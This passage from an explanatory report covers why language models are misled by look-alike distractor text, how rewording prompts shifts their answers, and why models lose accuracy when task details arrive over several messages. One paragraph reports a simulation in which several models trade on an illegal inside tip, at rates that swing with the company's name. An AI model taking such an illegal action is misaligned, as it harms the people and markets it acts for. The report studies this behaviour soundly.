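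Some of the look-alike text may not be irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it for the logic, mathematics and science tests, then checked that it didn't change the correct answer. A document that seems to offer evidence for another answer is a harder test than an irrelevant paragraph, because the model being tested has to choose which source to rely on.

### How relevant and look-alike text compete

Softmax gives a simple account of why resemblance matters. Suppose the token that a model needs has a score of 5 in some attention head, and one other token competes with it. If the other token has a score of *s*, its attention weight is

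$$\frac{e^s}{e^5+e^s}$$

An unrelated token with a score of 0 gets 0.7% of the weight, but a look-alike with a score of 4.5 gets 38%. With the look-alike, more than a third of the mixture the head passes on comes from the wrong token. Together, 90 unrelated tokens would draw as much weight as that one look-alike.

In the soap problem, a query for how often someone buys something would match both "2 months" and "10 months", but would match the neighbour's shoe size poorly. The formula has no term for whether a matching fact belongs in the calculation.

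If this account is right, similar text should do little harm when the question contains something that identifies the right information. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found this in five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters when they surrounded a problem with others that varied in how similar they were to it. Similar problems lowered accuracy in arithmetic, and especially in analogies where each surrounding problem suggested a different rule. Similar problems did no such harm when the model had to follow a chain of changes, such as A becoming B and B becoming C, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

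Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, report a similar result for logic. They gave 16 open models four linked rules of the form "if X then Y", along with up to 128 irrelevant rules about other made-up names. Nine models stayed at or above 95% accuracy throughout. However, the correct answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% by giving it every time. The seven models without reasoning training also usually answered "True" when the rules contradicted each other. Models such as gpt-oss 20B provide better evidence, because they detected most of the contradictions and still made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules.

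Competing scores don't explain everything, because a model can attend to a passage and still correctly dismiss it. What it does with the passage depends on its training. Shi and colleagues point out that most test problems, like exam problems, include only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on many such problems could learn that every number in a question is there to be used. This would explain why a plausible clause did more harm than a neutral one with the same numbers, and why Shi and colleagues found that telling a model it may ignore irrelevant information helps.

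### Attention as a cause of the errors

To look for a direct link between attention and mistakes, Lee and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant figures added as distractors. For example, a question about owning a cat and a dog also mentioned what the animals might weigh. When the model answered wrongly, far more of its strong attention weights were on the distractor than when it answered correctly.

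This is a correlation in one small model. Attention to the distractor may have caused the errors. Or something else may have led the model to use the irrelevant figures, and it then attended to them because it was writing about them. Some questions may also have been confusing enough to cause both the attention and the errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model sometimes attends to a distractor to rule it out. To show a cause, researchers have to change what the attention heads do and see whether the answers change.

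Qu and Gomes did this with Llama 3.3 70B, first locating the stage at which the model goes wrong. They took problems that the model got wrong because of a distractor and replaced the internal vectors of the problem's text with those from a version with a neutral clause. Up to layer 22 of 80, this fully restored the probability of the correct answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect. Other tests indicated that the model uses the layers in between to choose which operations to perform, so the distractor seems to corrupt the plan for solving the problem rather than the arithmetic.

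They then looked in those layers for heads that attend to the distractor and affect whether the model starts writing about it. They found 163 that made this more likely and 134 that made it less likely. Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads in other layers. With both groups switched off, the model solved only 2% of the problems it had previously got right.

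This is much stronger evidence that attention heads play a causal role, but it doesn't divide them neatly into helpful and harmful ones. Doubling the output of the heads that favoured the distractor also corrected 33% of the wrong answers, probably because the same heads help plan ordinary solutions. The experiment also changed each head's whole output, not just the part that came from the distractor, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention to the irrelevant clause.

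Attention heads can also distract a model in a simpler way, by making it more likely to repeat words from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that this happens even with random words, and that switching off certain heads greatly reduces it. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes changes to such heads that reduce distraction with less harm to the model's normal answers. These experiments mostly concern short factual completions, so they may explain an irrelevant name in an answer better than a wrong plan in economics.

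### People get distracted too

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a single irrelevant clause could lower models' accuracy in school mathematics by up to 65%, and concluded that models rely on matching patterns rather than really reasoning. But Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant details also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

Harp and Mayer (1998) had students read about how lightning forms. Students whose text also contained interesting but irrelevant details remembered fewer of the main points and solved fewer related problems. Harp and Mayer concluded that the details led readers to organize the material around the wrong background knowledge. This loosely resembles the corrupted plan that Qu and Gomes describe, though the causes may differ.

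None of the studies of language models described here gave people the same problems, so we don't know whether economics students would lose more or less than 12 points on Akimitsu's exam. They might well lose some, since students also learn that exam questions rarely include unnecessary facts. Without a comparison with people, the drop shows that a model's answer is unreliable, but not that the model lacks an ability people have.

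People and models may still differ in which details mislead them. A person would be unlikely to confuse Maria's soap with her neighbour's shampoo, so a user who expects a chatbot to make only human mistakes may not check for this mistake.

### What helps

In 2023, adding a sentence that told Codex it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. Showing it a solved example with an irrelevant sentence helped about as much. Taking the most common of 20 sampled answers helped more, raising accuracy to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7% of the problems. The distractor had usually made the right answer less likely, but the model could still produce it.

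In Akimitsu's study, asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points whether or not the problem included the irrelevant passage, so the passage still lowered accuracy by about as much as before.

Lee and colleagues compared prompting with several kinds of training. In one, the model learned from example answers. In another, reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each correct answer. They also tried adding a second reward for picking out the useful text before answering, which they call a rationale-aware reward. The table gives plain averages for the same six tests, with look-alike text added:

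| Method | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 22 | 20 | 45 |
| Prompting | 23 | 20 | 48 |
| Training on example answers | 15 | 23 | 28 |
| Reward for correct answers | 26 | 33 | 47 |
| Reward for correct answers and for finding the useful text | 29 | 32 | 49 |

Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce a lucky guess or a remembered fact, while the second reward favours answers based on the right text. Lee and colleagues report that the second reward steadily reduced the share of responses in which the distractor misled the model's reasoning. But on these six tests it added only 2 or 3 points for the Qwen models and nothing for the Llama model. Most of the Llama model's improvement came from the reward for correct answers. For the largest model, prompting did nearly as well as either reward.

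Changing a model's internal vectors directly has so far achieved less. Gupta and colleagues shifted the vectors towards patterns they had measured in cleaner prompts, which raised scores on two sets of questions about long documents by an average of 0.42 points out of 100.

Leaving the paragraph out is the surest remedy, but the user has to know it is irrelevant. Someone who can't tell may do better to ask the model which facts it used and check whether each belongs in the solution. In the soap problem, the user would immediately notice the ten months.

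## Asking one question in two wordings

A user who wants an eight-word reply can write "Answer using exactly eight words" or "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Both instructions ask for the same thing, but language models follow the first more often. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both wordings on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with targets of 5 to 12 words. The models hit the target 49.5% of the time with "exactly" and 28.9% with "avoid".

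Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone alters the prompt without changing its meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Typical gaps were smaller, but sensitivity remained with larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction training. How well a format worked for one model did little to predict how well it worked for another, so comparing two models in a single format may unfairly favour one of them.

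### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, or search its reply for a fixed pattern. A program that searches for "B" gives no credit when the model names the right option in words, and a small change in the prompt can make the model switch between the two forms.

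Researchers gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions on six tests. With the usual scoring, Gemma 2 9B's scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the 12 versions. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On a mathematics test whose scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, the program's results were about as steady as the judging model's.

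*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) offers similar evidence. Scoring several phrasings of each answer option instead of one brought the English and Spanish scores of four large open models closer together.

Rigid scoring exaggerated prompt sensitivity in some tests, but Hua and colleagues didn't rerun the 2023 experiments, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point gap it explains. They also had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each test. On 73% of the questions, all 12 versions of the instructions got the same verdict. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that wording hardly matters, but on the other 27%, at least one version changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, this happened on 48% of the questions.

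### Steady averages, changing answers

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change. If rewording the questions in a 100-question test makes 12 right answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen3, on reworded factual questions and mathematics problems. They used two automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning, and always took the most probable next token. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points. But on up to 23% of the questions in a test, the answer to the original wording was marked right when most answers across all the wordings were marked wrong, or the reverse.

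Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the researchers counted as different verdicts. GPT-3.5's verdict changed on 21.8% of one set of factual questions, although it had initially answered only 9% of them correctly.

Faulty rewordings may account for some of the rest. On school mathematics, every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average, and the weakest lost about as much as the strongest, as would happen if a small share of the reworded questions were broken. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the automatic checks in 92–98% of cases, depending on the test. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks didn't change their conclusions.

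Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. The 2026 paper *Hallucination-R1* describes a program trained to find rewordings that make a model fail, and considers only questions the model first answered correctly. GPT-5 got 5–10% of these wrong after a single rewording, depending on the test, and 12–25% wrong in at least one of several rewordings. These figures overstate the effect an ordinary user would see, because the program searches for rewordings that cause errors and the paper leaves out questions where rewording could correct a wrong answer.

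*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the models' accuracy, but it changed 8–23% of their answers.

### Instructions that mean the same

The word-count experiment avoids most of the scoring problem, because a program can count words without interpreting them. Zhan and colleagues used 100 short tasks and collected three replies to each wording. The table covers 11 of their 13 models and leaves out two Gemini models whose saved replies had technical problems.

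| Instruction, with N as the target | Replies with exactly N words | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | 1.00 |
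| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 2.96 |

The top row of the table is a double negative, so the results don't show that models struggle with negative instructions in general. Zhan and colleagues also tried a positive sentence that puts the number last: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". In nine models, this lowered success from 54.9% to 36.7%. The same models scored 33.8% with the worst "avoid" wording in the table. When the task was to produce data in a strict format, an "avoid" wording did best.

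In a study by Zhan and colleagues, five people judged whether each instruction required exactly N words. All five said yes to "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models followed it 12.2 points less often than the plain version. Wording also changed which model ranked first. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

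These results show how models behave when they answer directly, at least for GPT-5.5, whose reasoning the researchers turned off. A model that can draft a reply and count the words before answering might do much better. The test is also strict, because a reply one word too long fails just as one twenty words too long does. With a looser target of 8 to 12 words, six of the models succeeded 89.4% of the time with a plain instruction and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording.

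### Changes in conduct

Wording can also affect whether a model breaks a rule. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, from the foundation Aithos, describes a simulation in which a model trades shares for a struggling company and receives an illegal inside tip. Aithos wrote 36 versions of the scenario, changing names, punctuation, sentence structure and minor figures, and ran each one 300 times on seven models, most of them from 2025.

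Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent, with a gap of 88.7 percentage points between the versions in which it broke the law most and least often. When only the company's name changed, it traded illegally in 43.0% of runs for "Meridian Partners" and 88.3% for "Phoenix Asset Management", a difference too large to be chance with 300 runs of each. DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen models were also inconsistent, while GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

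Aithos concludes that models this inconsistent are unfit for any use that involves moral judgment. That seems fair for the four models that wavered. The three that always refused may be robust, or this scenario may be so far from anything they would do that changing the wording has no visible effect.

Other choices vary less with wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives models dilemmas such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 reworded prompts, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living creature first. As with accuracy, though, a steady overall rate doesn't rule out changes in individual choices.

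*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which some rewordings of a political statement switched a model from agreeing to disagreeing. Larger models were generally more consistent, but still sensitive to wording.

### How two wordings move apart inside a model

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) trace the effect of wording to the vectors inside a model. Each layer updates these vectors according to the context, so two prompts that mean the same thing but use different words receive different updates. The two prompts' vectors start close together and move apart layer by layer.

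To see how this can affect an answer, let $h$ be the internal vector for one wording and $\Delta h$ the difference between it and the vector for the other. Let $p$ be the probability of a particular next token. The gradient $g$ lists how steeply the logarithm of $p$ rises as each entry of $h$ increases. For small differences, the change in log probability is roughly the sum of each entry of $g$ times the matching entry of $\Delta h$. That sum can't be larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, so

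$$|\Delta \log p| \;\lesssim\; \|g\| \times \|\Delta h\|$$

In words, the change in log probability is at most about the size of the gradient times the distance between the two representations.

The formula gives the largest effect a rewording could have, and the actual effect may be smaller. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, the difference is (0.3, 0.4) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.3). Both have a length of 0.5, so the limit is 0.25. The actual change is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, which makes the token about 1.27 times as probable. If the difference were (0.3, −0.4), the distance and the limit would be the same, but the two products would cancel and the probability wouldn't change.

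In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two wordings grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier they trained, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them.

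The distances aren't fully comparable. The image vectors were scaled to a length of 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, so some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. The formula is also meant for small differences and may be inaccurate at a distance that large.

Better evidence comes from a test in which they changed the vectors directly. They ran the model on one wording, replaced its internal vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the other wording, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5 4B, this is how far apart the two wordings ended up:

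| Where they replaced the vector | Difference in log probability | Same difference as a ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

All 11 models showed the same pattern, so the gap between the vectors causes part of the difference in output. Later replacements worked better, which is less surprising because they leave fewer layers in which the two runs can separate again. The test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from attention and how much from the small networks that process each token separately.

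A twelvefold difference in probability doesn't necessarily mean the model favored a different answer. Liu and Chu mostly measured the probability that the next token would be the letter of the correct option. Some of their prompts ended with "Answer:" and others stopped after the last option, after which a model might well begin its answer with a word like "The". Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in older tests. It may also explain why, in most of the models, the instructions around a question affected next-token scores more than the question did.

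The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and some date from 2019. The account fits what is known about how transformers work, but nobody has shown that the distances grow the same way in the leading models of 2026.

### Close calls

Whether a shift inside the model changes its answer depends on how close the decision was. Suppose a model is choosing between "yes" and "no", and "yes" is ahead by some amount in raw score, the number that softmax turns into a probability. If other tokens are negligible, the probability of "yes" is

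$$p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{lead}}}$$

If the score for "yes" is 0.1 higher than the score for "no", "yes" has a probability of 52.5% and "no" has 47.5%. If a rewording shifts the scores by 0.2 in favour of "no", the percentages swap. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the user gets the opposite answer. With a lead of 3, "yes" starts at about 95% and the same shift lowers it only to 94%, so the user still gets "yes" and wouldn't notice the change.

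In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how small changes to a prompt affect the way open models use the words in a question. They hid different combinations of words in the question to estimate how much each combination contributed to the answer. Then they made minor changes to the surrounding prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", which in one case turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the most important contributions in the examples they examined switched sign or changed substantially in size.

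If close calls cause many of the flips, a reworded prompt should mostly move answers to a neighbouring option. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) found this pattern when it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by how exposed they are to automation. Across three rewordings of the instructions, 84–89% of 1,000 tasks kept the same label of "exposed" or "not exposed". On a finer scale of exposure, 96–98% of the labels stayed within one level of the original.

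A model can get a question right or wrong depending on its wording, even when the question is easy for a person. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven open models more than 60 million questions about whether an item belonged to a list of three or four. The models were right 98.6% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B correctly said that "East" was not in the list "Hearts, Clubs, Spades", but got it wrong when the list read "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". Which wordings were hard also varied by model, with some doing better when the list came before the item and others when it came after.

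### Typing errors, capitals and letters

Some effects of spelling begin before attention, when software splits the text into tokens. It may keep a common word whole but break a misspelling of it into several unusual pieces. Capital letters can also change the tokens, and different models split the same word differently. Qin and colleagues mention that Llama 2 7B receives "Elements" as two tokens, "Element" and "s", while Qwen3 8B receives it as one.

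This is also why language models have had trouble counting the letters in a word. If "strawberry" arrives as two or three tokens, the model must have learned in training how each piece is spelled. Writing the word letter by letter helps, because each letter then becomes a token that the model can use when processing later tokens.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in every tenth word of questions from four tests. Replacing the character with one from a neighbouring key lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on. The samples were small, so the drop in accuracy is more certain than the difference between the two modes. Filler words such as "um" and "you know" hardly lowered the accuracy of the open models in the main experiment, although they also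 made the prompts longer.

Some of these errors would mislead a human reader too. If "48 apples" becomes "84 apples", the question has changed, and nothing in the text reveals the mistake. Of the mathematics problems that four open models had previously solved, they got 77% wrong when swapped characters affected a number, compared with 33% when the errors fell only on other words. So the figures for mathematics overstate how badly models cope with harmless typing errors.

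The errors also drew attention towards the misspelled words, and Zhu and colleagues tested whether this caused the loss of accuracy. They ran open models on misspelled problems but gave them the attention scores from the correctly spelled versions. Three of the four models did significantly worse. When they restored the original token vectors and left the attention alone, only one model clearly improved. Restoring both recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models. Attending to the right tokens evidently doesn't help if their vectors are wrong, and the models may need to attend to the pieces of a misspelled word to work out what the user meant.

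Splitting a word isn't always harmful, though. Errors typical of scanned text broke words into more pieces than swapped letters did, but hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that those pieces were familiar from training. Ordinary rewording usually replaces one set of common tokens with another, so word-splitting explains much less of its effect.

Spell-checking helped in only two of four conditions, partly because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong one. Asking a small Llama model to repair the text was worse for questions about a passage. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote facts that the questions depended on.

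Reasoning doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to rewording either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models rate how well a robot had carried out an instruction, then reworded the instruction. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1's ratings more consistent across wordings but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent.

### When a rewording carries information

Two prompts can ask for the same thing and still reveal something different about the person asking. "How do I get rid of wasps?" probably comes from a householder, while "What are the approved methods of vespid control?" suggests a professional. A good answer might differ in vocabulary, in detail and in which products it mentions. A model that ignored such clues would be more consistent and less useful. (Patients' wording raises the same problem, with more at stake.)

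Researchers don't always separate this from real inconsistency. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of results about genes and asked each for a ranked list of 20. Two nearly identical prompts differed in emphasis, one on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect. GPT-5.2's two lists shared about 17 genes, Gemini's shared about 3, and Claude's were identical. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave almost the same list, so the differences came from the wording.

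Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges the difference in emphasis. A statistician could reasonably return different lists for them, so Gemini's low overlap isn't clearly a fault. Claude's consistency isn't clearly a strength either, because in three other tasks in the study, none of the genes it chose matched the reference list.

For a question with one right answer, such as a date or a sum, the asker's style may affect how a model explains the answer but shouldn't affect the answer itself. A changed answer to such a question is therefore better evidence of a weakness than a change in advice, tone or length.

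### Training models to ignore wording

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording. Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity considerably, while further examples helped less. Qin and colleagues measured changes in the models' internal workings, which only partly predict how often answers change.

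Developers can also train a model on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that different phrasings often push the model's parameters in opposite directions. This happened with at least two phrasings for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the changes, so changes of +3, +2 and −4 from three phrasings become a change of only +0.33.

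Sadrieh adapted two methods for combining separately trained models. Both choose the direction with more support and average only the adjustments in that direction, which gives +2.5 in this example. One first discards the smallest adjustments, and the other discards some at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

In models where training could change all the parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance in results across phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the typical swing by only about 30%, so much of the sensitivity remains. Training on more phrasings alone gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make individual answers more consistent.

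Sadrieh also found that a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation came from how particular phrasings combined with particular examples. A prompt that works well on one question may therefore do badly on the next, and a search for one ideal wording is unlikely to succeed.

Asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers is more promising. Faghih and colleagues had models reword questions for themselves and combine the results, which recovered some of the correct answers that a single wording had missed. A user can do the same by hand in separate conversations. If the answers disagree, the model was probably almost as likely to give one as another, and the answer is worth checking elsewhere.

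## A long conversation

A language model receives a chat as a single text, with markers showing where each message starts and who wrote it. When a user asks for a packing list for Norway and then writes "Make it lighter", the software sends the model the hidden instructions, the first message, the whole packing list and the new request. The model has no other record of having written the list.

The model's own replies soon make up most of this text. If each user message has 100 tokens and each reply has 400, the model writes its tenth reply from 4,600 tokens, 3,600 of which are its own. It can therefore draw on a mistake in its third reply as readily as on the facts the user supplied.

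### When a chat outgrows the context window

At that rate, a chat would need about 2,000 exchanges to fill a context window of a million tokens. Attached documents fill it much faster, and so do coding sessions in which the model reads files and test results. Once the text no longer fits, the software has to remove some of it. If it drops the oldest messages, a nut allergy the user mentioned at the start can't affect a recipe at the end. If it replaces them with a summary, the allergy can affect the recipe only if the summary includes it.

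To manage long conversations, coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor discard old results and reasoning, summarize early turns as the conversation nears the context limit, and let users clear the history by hand, according to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026). In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues propose condensing the history in the background during the chat.

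Saved memory in a chatbot also works by adding text. The software stores short notes, such as "allergic to nuts", outside the model and inserts them into the context of later chats. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model different texts, and an outdated note can affect an answer even when the user hasn't mentioned the subject in that chat.

Losing part of the history often does little harm. Huang and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer later messages from real conversations with different amounts of history. GPT-5 judged the answers and often found them as good or better when each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary. Removing the whole history clearly made the answers worse, although 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own.

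### The same task at once or in pieces

Models have more trouble when a user spreads the details of one task over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 600 instructions covering six kinds of task and split each into pieces.

In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to collect 60. The answer is 5 hours, because he gains 12 an hour. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in separate messages.

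Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers ran every instruction ten times per model in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. They also tried putting all the pieces into one message as a list, to check that splitting the instructions hadn't lost any information. GPT-4.1 had these average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
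|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower on average when models received one piece per message. When they received the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but the scores it lists for individual models and tasks show an average fall from about 67 to about 40.

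Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem in both models the researchers tested for this. But the same models translated a German document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time. A model can translate most sentences without knowing what comes later, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

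Laban and colleagues split the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They measured aptitude, their term for a model's ability, by its 90th-percentile score over ten runs, which is close to its best. Unreliability was the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. With one piece per message, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart on average.

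The split depends partly on how the researchers scored the tasks. On four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that drops from ten correct runs to six still has an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Most partial losses therefore count as lost reliability. Even so, the high aptitude shows that the models could often combine facts from separate messages, but didn't do so consistently.

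Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem. Setting it to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the original instruction. When the instruction was split into one piece per message, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Small differences can still occur at temperature 0, and a single different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

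### Newer models

The loss is smaller in some 2026 models, but it hasn't disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models at temperature 0. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the 2025 experiment. Li and colleagues also limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and they didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

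*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the software retrieved documents for the model. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This drop is weaker evidence because a follow-up may be harder than the question before it.

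### How an early guess persists

If the user has given Jay's speed and target but hasn't yet mentioned the melting, a model might answer "3 hours". That is reasonable given the incomplete question, but the answer becomes part of the context. When the user mentions the melting, the model could start again and get the correct answer, 5 hours. Or it could adjust its earlier answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them. The result, 4.2 hours, is wrong because snowballs keep melting while he makes the replacements.

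Laban and colleagues found that models often behaved this way, answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions and then relying on their earlier answers. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the others did. This may be why they performed no better.

Huang and colleagues describe a real chat in which a user asked for code that groups data using a method called UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another method. The model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new version and introduced a bug when its earlier code was in the context, but wrote a correct program when that code was left out.

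To test whether earlier replies cause such failures, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the model write the last reply again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The researchers also edited single replies and repeated 60 of the edits that had made the most difference. Only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

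The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 because the effect varied between tasks. Deleting earlier replies raised scores by 22 points when the model had to write commands for other software, but lowered them by 13 points when it had to write code, perhaps because the deleted code was worth keeping. The shorter context doesn't explain the gains. In a smaller sample, replacing replies with "Acknowledged", repeated to match the original length, raised scores by 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points from using the word once.

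Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. The harmful replies weren't always the most recent. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention a reply received didn't show whether removing it would help.

### Starting again

Repeating all the facts in a new chat works better than repeating them in the old one. Laban and colleagues compared the two on four of the tasks:

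| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in the first message of a new chat | 84.4 | 90.9 |

In the last two rows, the model had just received all the facts together. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower in the old chat than in a new one, most likely because its earlier attempts remained in the context. Getting another random try doesn't explain the gap, because the model also gets one when the facts are repeated at the end of the old chat.

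Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to collect everything they have said so far, then paste the result into a new chat. Users should read this summary before pasting it, because the model writes it with its earlier wrong guesses still in its context and may include one as a fact. Working code or an approved draft should go into the new chat too. If saved memory is on, the new chat may also contain notes from the old one.

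Later research suggests that training can prevent much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes further training that teaches models to hold back until they have enough information. The models learned from answers they had themselves given when they had complete instructions. The training largely closed the gap in five models, so attention to earlier replies doesn't make the loss inevitable.

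The simulated users may also make the loss look larger than it would be with real people. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that these users never correct a model's false assumptions. A person who read "3 hours" might reply that the snowballs melt. The paper attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, and reports that rewriting users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues, however, think models may do even worse in real conversations, because their simulated users always eventually provided all the necessary information.

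### Giving up a correct answer

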